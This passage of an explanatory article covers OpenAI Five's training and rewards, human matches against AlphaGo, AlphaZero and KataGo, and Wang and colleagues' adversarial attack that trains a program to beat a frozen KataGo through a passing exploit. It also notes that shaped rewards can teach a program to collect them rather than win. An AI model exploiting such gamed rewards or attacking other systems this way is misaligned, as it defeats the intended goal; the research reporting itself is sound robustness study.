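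| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Ratio × *A* | Clipped ratio × *A* | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

In the first row, a good action became more likely, but the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12. In the second row, a bad action became less likely, and the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 0.08. The last two rows show changes in the wrong direction, which can happen because every adjustment to the network affects many actions at once. In these rows, the minimum is the unclipped value, so undoing the change still raises the objective.

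The full objective also includes a penalty for errors in the value output and an *entropy* bonus. The bonus is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, which keeps the program trying alternatives. OpenAI weighted this bonus at 0.01 early in training and 0.001 later. In short tests, a lower starting weight slowed learning because the program explored too little, and a higher one was much worse because the program acted too randomly.

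Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit, mainly because of a very low score on one task. These tests used small networks, and OpenAI did not repeat the comparison on Dota 2. Early in the project, OpenAI considered several other methods and chose PPO because it was the first to make progress. PPO has since become one of the most popular methods of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective in its work on language models.

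For OpenAI Five, one round of training went as follows:

1. Thousands of processors ran games, and a separate group of graphics processors chose the actions with a recent version of the network.
2. After every 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of game time, the game machines sent off their records without waiting for the game to end.
3. Another group of graphics processors drew random samples from these records and changed the network's settings in 32 small steps, using the advantage estimates and the PPO objective.
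4. The system published the new version of the network, and the games in progress continued with it.

At first, OpenAI collected whole games before training on them. By then the earliest records were hours old, and learning from them was often useless or harmful. In later tests, even a delay of about eight versions of the model, or a few minutes of real time, slowed learning considerably. OpenAI Five used each piece of data about once. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, which is odd because Schulman and colleagues had presented making several passes over the same data as a main benefit of PPO.

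### What the program received rewards for

Besides the reward for winning, OpenAI gave rewards during the game for events that experienced players consider good or bad. Members of the team chose the amounts at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards. Some examples:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
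| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

OpenAI Five received a negative reward for each kill because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded too. Without the deduction, the total reward for a kill would have been too high.

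Extra rewards of this kind can teach a program to collect them instead of winning. Schulman and colleagues' paper on advantage estimation summarises a known way to prevent this. A designer gives every situation a score and rewards only changes in the score, so a program that gains points and then loses them ends up with nothing extra. Such rewards don't change which policy is best. OpenAI followed the idea loosely, but the guarantee doesn't apply to its rewards because, for instance, a hero who gains gold and then loses it keeps the reward.

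OpenAI later found a sign that earning rewards was not quite the same as winning. When a team member set 128 of the network's values to zero, the changed version won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Training had not produced this improvement, and Berner and colleagues think this is because the change left the total reward about the same.

OpenAI also adjusted the rewards in three ways. First, it subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Otherwise, both teams could earn high rewards by avoiding each other and gathering gold. After the subtraction, one team's gain is the other's loss, as with the result of the game.

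The second adjustment reduced rewards as the game went on, because heroes grow stronger and collect far more of them late in a game. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks earned about 0.8 instead of 6, while a win still earned 5.

The third, *team spirit*, controls how far teammates share their rewards:

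hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, with τ = 0.3 that hero receives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the real aim, since a hero should sometimes give up its own gold or life for the team. But it gives heroes credit for things they had no part in, which makes learning noisier. In short tests, no sharing worked best at the very start, but moderate sharing soon did better. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the training of OpenAI Five.

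To test whether the extra rewards were necessary, OpenAI ran a small experiment with a reward based only on winning or losing. It measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player rated about 8.3 points above its opponent should win 80 per cent of games. A simple hand-written program scores about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. The program trained with only the win-or-loss reward reached 155, but it learned much more slowly than with the full set of rewards and seemed weaker early in the game. A program can therefore learn to play reasonably well without the extra rewards, but nobody has shown that one could reach championship level without them.

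### Varied opponents and varied games

The latest version of the network played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the other 20 per cent. OpenAI included the older versions because it was worried about *strategy collapse*, in which a program learns to beat its latest version but loses the ability to handle other opponents. AlphaZero always plays against its latest network.

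The system gave each older version a quality score and chose versions with higher scores as opponents more often. A version's score fell when the current network beat it and stayed the same when the current network lost. Over time, the network therefore kept facing the older versions that were still hard to beat and rarely faced the easy ones.

OpenAI also randomised parts of the training games. In March 2017, an early one-on-one version beat other programs but had trouble against people. Randomising properties such as health and speed during training solved much of this problem, and OpenAI kept the approach for the team game. For those games, the company drew both teams' heroes at random, varied the items they bought, and made random changes to their starting level, gold, speed and strength.

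Some of these changes encouraged the program to try things it otherwise wouldn't. Roshan is a powerful monster that gives a valuable reward to the team that kills it. Early in training, Roshan killed every hero that came near, so the program would have learned to stay away permanently. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health, sometimes close to zero, so that even weak heroes sometimes killed it.

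At another stage, all five heroes kept moving together along one of the three main paths across the map, which won fights but left the resources elsewhere to the enemy. OpenAI then assigned heroes to paths at random and took away 0.15 points for each second a hero spent away from its assigned path. In a later test, the program learned about as well without this rule. OpenAI published no similar tests of most of the other changes, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

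### How far ahead the training counts rewards

The discount factor γ sets how strongly a distant reward affects what the program learns now. A reward *k* decisions away counts only γ<sup>*k*</sup> times its full amount. Berner and colleagues turn this into a *horizon* in game time:

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ)

*T* is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon *H* is 0.133 / (1 − 0.9993) = 190 seconds. Berner and colleagues give 180 seconds, and the difference comes from rounding γ. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. A reward 190 seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away about 4 per cent.

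To test whether a longer horizon would help, OpenAI took a skilled network trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued training copies of it with longer horizons, plus one with the same horizon for comparison. The copies with longer horizons won more often against the original network, with smaller and smaller gains up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes. OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's own horizon from 1 minute to 14 minutes, at which a reward ten minutes away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

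The test is good evidence that a game this long doesn't need a different kind of method, such as *hierarchical* reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets goals for another. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed it would. The test started from a network that could already play well, but the experiment with the win-or-loss reward started from scratch, with a horizon of about an hour, and that program also learned, though only to a modest level.

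### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained for only about 180 days of the ten months because of restarts and reversals. By the match with OG, updating the network had taken 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. This figure leaves out the processors that ran the games and chose the actions, and updating the network made up only about 30 per cent of the cost.

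Each OpenAI Five update used a batch of 1 to 3 million time steps, while each AlphaZero update used 4,096 positions. In tests early in training, a batch eight times as large cut the number of updates needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about 2.5. Large batches therefore saved time but used more computing in total. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

An earlier version of OpenAI Five lost to professional teams in August 2018. OpenAI credits the later victories to a single major change, eight times as much training. The extra training probably explains most of the improvement, but OpenAI also changed the system itself. Days after the losses, it doubled the size of the LSTM, which raised the number of parameters from about 44 million to 157 million. Over the following months, it added new inputs and actions.

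### Changing the network without starting again

The developer of Dota 2 updates the game regularly, and OpenAI kept improving the program's inputs and actions. Each change would normally mean training a new network. Instead, OpenAI used a set of techniques it named *surgery* to adapt the existing network without loss of skill. It did this more than twenty times.

The simplest case is adding an input. Suppose one unit in the network computes 0.5*a* + 0.2*b* from two inputs, and OpenAI wants to add a third, *c*, such as the time until certain creatures appear. OpenAI gives *c* a starting weight of 0, so *c* has no effect at first and the program plays exactly as it did before. Further training can then change the weight if the new information is useful.

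Doubling the LSTM was harder, because its outputs feed back into it. If all the new weights had started at zero, the new units would have stayed identical, and large random weights would have disrupted play. OpenAI used small random values, the largest that did not noticeably lower the program's rating.

OpenAI introduced new actions and rules gradually, first in a few training games and eventually in all of them. It once gave the network immediate control of *buyback*, an action that lets a dead hero return to the game for gold, and the network used it badly at first. The network then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which every player misused buyback, and it became much weaker.

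To check the benefits and drawbacks of surgery, OpenAI trained a second network, *Rerun*, from scratch with the final version of the game and the final design.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2018 to April 2019 | May to July 2019 |
| Computing for updates (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 (up to the OG match) | 150 ± 5 |
| Graphics processors updating the network | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
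| Processors running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Final horizon | 840 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Final team spirit | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Rerun, a network trained from scratch, used about 20 per cent of OpenAI Five's computing and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. Repeated surgery on OpenAI Five's network had kept the program playable throughout the project, but that network had levelled off below what a fresh one could reach.

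Rerun relied on a design and settings that the ten months of work had produced, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have saved 80 per cent of the compute from the start. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again after every major change would have taken 40 months. Rerun's 98 per cent win rate was against one related program, so it doesn't measure how Rerun would have done against people.

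The order of learning mattered even with the final design. Rerun's rating fell as it began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. With the item banned, the rating kept rising. OpenAI Five had first encountered the Rapier late in training, when its heroes already shared all their rewards. Berner and colleagues suspect that with less sharing, the item made rewards too unpredictable for the value output to learn, but they did not test this.

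### What OpenAI left out of the game

Besides limiting the game to 17 heroes, OpenAI removed the Illusion Rune and three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) because the program could not control several units at once. The restrictions had been much tighter in June 2018, when the program beat its first amateur teams. At that time, both sides had the same five heroes, and the game had no Roshan and no *wards*, which players place to see distant parts of the map.

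Scripts written by OpenAI's programmers handled some decisions that human players make themselves. They set the order in which a hero improved its abilities, which items it bought and which of those it kept ready for use. They also controlled the *courier*, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. To vary the purchases during training, the scripts sometimes added items that people often buy for a given hero. According to Berner and colleagues, the system used no other data from human games. OpenAI believed the program could have learned to make these decisions too, perhaps better than the scripts did, but saw no need for this once the program was strong enough to win.

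Choosing the heroes before a match was also separate from the trained policy. The network had an additional output that predicted the probability of winning, and OpenAI used it to rate all 4,900,896 ways of forming two teams from the 17 heroes. OpenAI Five used search only at this stage, when a conventional program looked through the possible choices and picked the hero that left its team best off against the strongest replies.

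It is unclear how well the method would have coped with more heroes. In short tests early in training, a program learning 80 heroes progressed only about 20 per cent more slowly than one learning 17. But when OpenAI spent several weeks expanding the main program to as many as 25 heroes, the program played the new ones only about as well as the top 5 per cent of players, which was too weak to face professionals.

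## How far above human players are these systems, and under what conditions?

In Go and chess, top players no longer have a realistic chance against the best programs on even terms. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of Dota 2, but they played only two games. The table lists the main matches against people.

| Match | Program | Terms | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
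| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Even | 4 of 5 |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Even | 3 of 3 |
| Two professional teams, August 2018 | OpenAI Five (early version) | Restricted Dota 2 | 0 of 2 |
| OG, April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Restricted Dota 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Shin Jin-seo, July 2026 | KataGo, 20 seconds per move | Two-stone head start for Shin | 1 of 3 |

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

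Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles when he met AlphaGo in Seoul, and he expected to win easily. The only serious games he could study were AlphaGo's games against the European champion Fan Hui from five months earlier, and the program had improved a lot since. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Go players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. According to David Silver of DeepMind, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), some players thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

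Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo's policy network had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably explored it very little. AlphaGo answered badly, but its estimated chance of winning stayed at about 70 per cent for several moves and fell sharply only around move 87, after its position had already worsened. Later analysis found a reply that would have defeated the wedge, but the game showed that a program stronger than Lee overall could misjudge a complicated fight for several moves in a row.

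AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals, and a few months later it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it gave up points whenever this made the win safer. Its half-point win in the first game, the smallest possible margin, therefore doesn't show that Ke came close to winning.

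DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero gives the version that beat Lee an Elo rating of 3,739 and Master a rating of 4,858. That difference implies that the older version would win only about one game in 630 against Master. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. These ratings may exaggerate how much each new version gained against people, because they come largely from games between related programs, and a small advantage over a near-copy can produce a large rating difference. Games against people couldn't show the size of those gains either, because the people lost nearly all of them.

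### AlphaZero and the dispute over Stockfish

Google DeepMind (2026) writes that AlphaZero beat "not only the top human players" but also the best chess programs. The two AlphaZero papers report matches only against programs, but a system that beats the best chess programs would very likely beat the best human players too. World champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to Deep Fritz in 2006, and chess programs were far stronger by 2017.

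In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against another program in each of chess, shogi and Go. In chess, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In shogi, it beat Elmo, the reigning computer champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the Stockfish match. Tord Romstad, who co-created Stockfish, pointed out that DeepMind had fixed the thinking time at one minute per move. Stockfish normally spends extra time on positions that need it, and its developers had put a lot of work into this feature. DeepMind had also run it on 64 threads (parallel search processes) with 1 gigabyte for its *hash table*, which stores positions it has already analysed. Romstad considered this far too little memory for so many threads. The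 version was a year old and had no opening book, the stored library of good first moves that chess programs often use. DeepMind published only ten of the games, all wins for AlphaZero.

DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in its 2018 *Science* paper with a new match of 1,000 games. It copied the settings Stockfish had used in 2016 to win the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known tournament for chess programs.

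| | Preprint (2017) | *Science* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Tables of solved endgames for Stockfish | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

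Converted to Elo, AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. The critics were probably right that the first match had overstated its lead, although the program had also changed between the two papers. AlphaZero still won clearly, and it won all the further matches that DeepMind ran against a newer development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from opening positions chosen by people or the TCEC organisers. It also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The results in shogi and Go hardly changed, with AlphaZero winning 91 per cent of its games against Elmo and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero.

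The objection that AlphaZero and Stockfish played on unequal hardware has no good answer. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and there is no agreed way to compare their computing power. Outsiders couldn't repeat the match on hardware of their own choosing because DeepMind kept AlphaZero private.

### The strongest chess engines since AlphaZero

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method in the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a TCEC season in 2019. Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adding a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors, a design Yu Nasu had developed for shogi. They kept the alpha-beta search and later removed the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish soon regained first place and has won most major engine tournaments since.

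In 2026, Stockfish is still generally considered the strongest chess engine, with Leela among its closest rivals. Stockfish still uses the older search method, but AlphaZero influenced how it learns, because much of the training data for its network comes from Leela, which learns the way AlphaZero did. Both engines are almost certainly stronger than the AlphaZero of 2018, though it has never played their current versions.

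### OpenAI Five against professional teams

In early August 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of mostly former professionals by two games to one. Later that month it played two games at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. It lost the first to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team, and the second to a group of well-known Chinese players. Both games lasted more than 40 minutes, and OpenAI reported that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.

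These games were harder for OpenAI Five than the earlier ones. The opponents were much stronger. A third party had picked the heroes for both sides, whereas the program had chosen its own in the games it won earlier that month. OpenAI had also just lifted a major restriction on couriers, so the program had little time to train under the new rule.

Eight months later, on 13 April 2019, the much more heavily trained version of OpenAI Five played OG in San Francisco. It won the first game in about 38 minutes and the second in about 21. OG had won The International in 2018 and won it again in August 2019, so OpenAI Five beat a team near the peak of its ability. But the match used a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five had done nearly all of its training under the same kind of restrictions, while professionals build their experience in the full game.

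### Did OpenAI Five have an unfair advantage?

A computer can react almost instantly, which is an advantage in a real-time game, so OpenAI slowed the program down. OpenAI Five's responses took effect five to eight game frames after it observed something, a delay of 167 to 267 milliseconds (217 on average). A typical person takes about 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple, expected visual signal, and longer if they have to choose between several responses.

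OpenAI Five's average reaction time was close to the human range, but people react that fast only when they are looking at the right place. OpenAI Five received all visible information at once, so it could respond just as quickly to an event anywhere on the map. It also knew exact distances and amounts of health that people have to estimate from the screen. A human team divides its attention among five players, who have to tell each other what they see.

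How much these advantages contributed to the wins is unclear. When OpenAI raised the reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds in the summer of 2018, it saw no change in how the program played, and it attributed the program's strength to teamwork more than reflexes. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to have decided the match. But OpenAI never limited the program's view of the game data in a match against a professional team, so the effect of the full view remains unmeasured.

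### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

When games on equal terms can't reveal how much stronger one Go player is, the standard way to measure the difference is to give the weaker player extra stones at the start. Shin Jin-seo began each of his three games against KataGo in July 2026 with two black stones on the board, and KataGo received a komi of only half a point. In an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse values this head start at about one and a half moves, or 18 points.

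Son, who covered the first game for *Korea JoongAng Daily*, reports that Shin chose the handicap himself. Shin had ruled out an even game and thought three stones would make him the favourite. According to The Korea Times, however, many other experts thought a single win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that a six-stone handicap might be necessary against the top programs.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by overtime of 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The program ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that it could not compute during Shin's turns. Korea JoongAng Daily puts its search at about 26,000 variations in 20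 seconds. If these are visits, that is still about six times the 4,096 visits at which Wang and colleagues judged an earlier network far better than any living player. The newspapers did not name the network Shin played.

Morse says KataGo also played without its handicap mode. In part of KataGo's training, one side searches more than the other, so the network learns which moves work against an opponent who can't calculate as far. Handicap mode uses this training to complicate the game. With the mode off, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, which is a poor assumption when it starts 18 points behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes.

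Even so, KataGo handles handicaps better than a program trained exactly like AlphaZero would. AlphaZero's value output predicts only who will win, so in a badly losing position it rates nearly all moves as equally hopeless. KataGo also tries to improve the score, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* gives this as the reason KataGo keeps finding strong moves from far behind.

#### How Shin prepared

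Shin had studied with KataGo every day for years. Before the match he played many practice games against a program of similar strength. At first he could not win any with two stones, but his results improved. He planned to avoid fighting in the match. Korea JoongAng Daily reported before the first game that he had told reporters his chances were below 10 per cent if the game turned into a fight, but 60 to 70 per cent if he could reach the endgame with his lead intact.

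#### The three games

In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move made Shin's preparation useless. It placed a stone three spaces from Shin's corner stone, a move that Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said on television he had never seen. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point. Morse thinks KataGo would be extremely unlikely to choose this move with handicap mode off, and has no explanation for it.

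Shin kept his lead into the middle of the game. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용* identifies his 90th move as the first serious mistake. Around move 102, he tried to capture a large white group in the centre. The group escaped, and KataGo then captured five black stones in the lower right corner. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 29 points behind and with almost two hours left on his clock.

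In the second game, two days later, the players followed a known corner sequence for 53 moves. It filled about a quarter of the board and left less room for KataGo to catch up. Many professionals still make mistakes in this sequence, but Shin had memorised the correct replies from his work with KataGo. Morse points out that the program had no information that he knew them. Its search treated the sequence as difficult for both sides.

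Shin later broke his own rule and started a fight by cutting a large white group in two. He said he checked his clock first and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that his estimated chance of winning, which had stayed at about 99 per cent, fell to 89 per cent during KataGo's counterattack. At one point he thought he was going to lose. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours.

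KataGo opened the third game, on 21 July, with a different corner move. Shin knew a reply that had given him good results in practice, but after almost two and a half minutes on his first move, he chose another because he wanted to try something new. He then played quietly, took territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. He had started about 18.5 points ahead, so he lost only 7 points over his 110 or so moves, or about 0.06 points per move.

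Morse doesn't believe that Shin could have played KataGo almost evenly without the head start, even though 7 points is less than the usual komi. Shin could give up a little of his lead whenever this made the position simpler, which a player without a lead can't do. He said that in an even game he would have to fight, which he had tried to avoid in this match.

#### Did he use a known flaw?

Morse says the wins did not involve KataGo's known weakness, which concerns rings of stones. The newspaper reports also describe ordinary strong play, with a memorised opening, one successful fight and careful defence of a lead. Shin did use his knowledge of the program. He prepared sequences he expected from it and knew that it takes few risks when behind. Human professionals prepare for each other in much the same way, and he still had to play well for more than 200 moves to win.

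#### What the result measures

Shin said he could not claim "with confidence" that he would beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and he ranked his victory below Lee Sedol's single win on even terms.

A simple calculation supports his caution. According to Morse, FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, wins about 90 per cent of fast online games in which it gives professionals the same two-stone handicap. A player with a 10 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three only about 3 per cent of the time, so Shin's chance per game was probably much higher under these conditions. But a player with a 30 per cent chance per game would do so about 22 per cent of the time, so three games are too few to show whether Shin would win a longer series.

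The newspapers' estimate that Shin had a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of a game assumes that both players are as strong as KataGo. Shin lost the first game with that starting advantage, and most professionals lose to FineArt with it. For the third game, the Korea Times reports that his estimated chance never fell below 95 per cent, while Kyunghyang Shinmun gives 99.

The match suggests that the best human player, with plenty of time, is roughly two stones weaker than KataGo at these settings. The difference would probably be larger if KataGo used its handicap mode and computed during Shin's turns. Morse says the sponsors plan to repeat the match every year and may turn both on next time.

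### How human players have changed

By the time of the match, people had been learning from Go programs for ten years. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without this training, Shin would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human opening sequences in the corners during its training, then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study. In Korea, most professionals train with KataGo. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that Shin's moves matched a program's first choice 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent for all players (Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*).

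The strongest evidence that professionals understand Go better, and aren't just copying programs' moves, comes from a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues cite. The study used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties. One weakness of this method is that a program did the rating, so a player who copied programs would get a high score almost automatically. But KataGo and its relatives are much stronger than people in ordinary positions, so moves closer to theirs are usually better.

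Morse says he tests an idea by playing it and checking whether KataGo's score estimate rises or falls, then tries to work out why. Before such programs existed, he would have had to ask stronger players, and probably travel to Asia to find enough of them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, makes a similar point about women, who used to have little access to the circles where the top men trained. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, but a few such successes can't show how much of women's progress came from the programs.

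Nam says top players can imitate the programs' moves but haven't worked out the general principles behind them. Many openings now look alike. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his match, complains that Go is no longer an art because players copy moves from an answer key.

### What the wins establish, and what they leave untested

Large-scale self-play can exceed human skill when the rules are fixed, a program can simulate the game exactly, and winning is clearly defined. Chess, shogi and Go meet all these conditions. The method also worked in Dota 2, which has hidden information, real-time play and teams, although OpenAI had to simplify the game, add rewards, and adapt the network whenever the developer changed the rules. Matches in board and video games cannot show how well the method would do on tasks that lack a reliable simulator or an undisputed result.

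The matches also provide little evidence about robustness. Lee and Ke could not practise against the versions of AlphaGo they faced, and OG had only two games to find a weakness. Shin could play against KataGo as often as he liked, but he used his preparation to get better at protecting a lead. None of them set out to find positions that the program consistently misjudges. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, and their success led to a dispute over whether such a program should be called superhuman.

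## How was a superhuman Go program made to lose to a weak player?

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The program won almost every game against KataGo, although human beginners can beat the program. One of the researchers then learned its strategy from the game records and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The team published a first attack in November 2022 and added a much more serious one in later versions of the same paper. The paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2023.

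The project grew out of a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, had built to confuse KataGo. The paper shows a similar position, in which Black can always win by connecting two black groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black still lost 40 per cent of the games. But such a position would almost never come up in real play, so these losses don't show that an opponent could beat KataGo from an empty board.

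### What the attacker can do

The adversary plays as an ordinary opponent, so it can only place stones or pass. During training, the attacker can also give KataGo's network any position and see the move probabilities and estimated result, but can't read the network's settings, or *weights*. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access, which Wang and colleagues call *grey-box*. They also assume that KataGo never changes, as is normal for a program after its release.

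The victim in the main tests was b40c256-s11840935168, the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. The paper calls it *Latest*.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues call their training method *victim-play*. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of the victim, KataGo, instead of against itself. It trains only on positions where it is to move, because training on KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

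The adversary's network starts with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have required access to KataGo's weights, and Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to favour finding weaknesses over simply producing a stronger Go player. The network is small, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's Latest network needs.

AlphaZero's search uses one network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when a program plays against itself. Wang and colleagues designed a search called *adversarial MCTS* that uses two networks, the adversary's and KataGo's. On the adversary's turns, it selects moves with the adversary's network, by much the same rule as AlphaZero. On KataGo's turns, it picks a move at random, weighted by the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.

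This changes which moves get a high value. Suppose the adversary can threaten a large group, and KataGo has only one defence, which its policy network gives a probability of 2 per cent. An ordinary search that found the defence would assume that KataGo plays it and reject the threat. Adversarial MCTS follows the defence in only about 2 of every 100 visits. If every other reply loses, the threat's average value is about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, so the adversary plays it, although it would be a bad move against a good player.

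The prediction is accurate only if KataGo plays without search, because a search may find the defence even if the policy network rates it poorly. A *recursive* version of the method runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues therefore used the non-recursive version for training and for most of their tests, even when KataGo searched heavily.

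An adversary that starts with random settings loses almost every game against a strong opponent. It can still learn from those games because it copies KataGo's extra predictions, such as who will own each point. To give it a chance of winning, Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak KataGo networks and moved on to the next one when it won more than half its games. For the second attack, this *curriculum* had 28 stages. In the first eleven, the adversary played increasingly strong networks without search. In the rest, it played the last of those networks with increasing amounts of search, from 2 to 131,072 visits per move, and the required win rate rose to 75 per cent.

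### The passing attack

The first adversary played against Latest with Latest's search turned off. The adversary used 600 visits per move and won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9 per cent. Its training took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, which is 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train Latest.

In one game, the adversary plays Black, takes the bottom-right corner and leaves stones in the areas that KataGo controls, where human players would consider them dead. KataGo is far ahead by any normal judgement, and it passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no white stones. KataGo's much larger territory doesn't count, because black stones remain in it, so Black wins. The rule that removes stones inside pass-alive groups doesn't help, because KataGo passes before its groups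 are pass-alive.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent. It predicted a win by 135 points on average, but was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network estimated the adversary's chances at 98.6 per cent, almost exactly its true win rate, so neural networks of this type can evaluate these positions correctly if they have trained on them.

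A small amount of search is enough to stop the attack. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15 per cent of games to the standard version of the adversary. The recursive version won 88 per cent at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16, and at 32 or more visits the adversary couldn't exploit KataGo. When KataGo played without search, even a simple script that made random moves near the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White.

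### Is it only a trick with the scoring rules?

Human players would have scored these games as wins for KataGo. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo passed because it was following human conventions, and that the adversary won on a technicality.

KataGo has features for playing by those conventions, including a setting that encourages it to pass when a game is practically over, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as an input to its network, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. Wu told the team that games under exactly these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or 10 or even 20 per cent if rule sets that differ only in details such as ko and self-capture are included.

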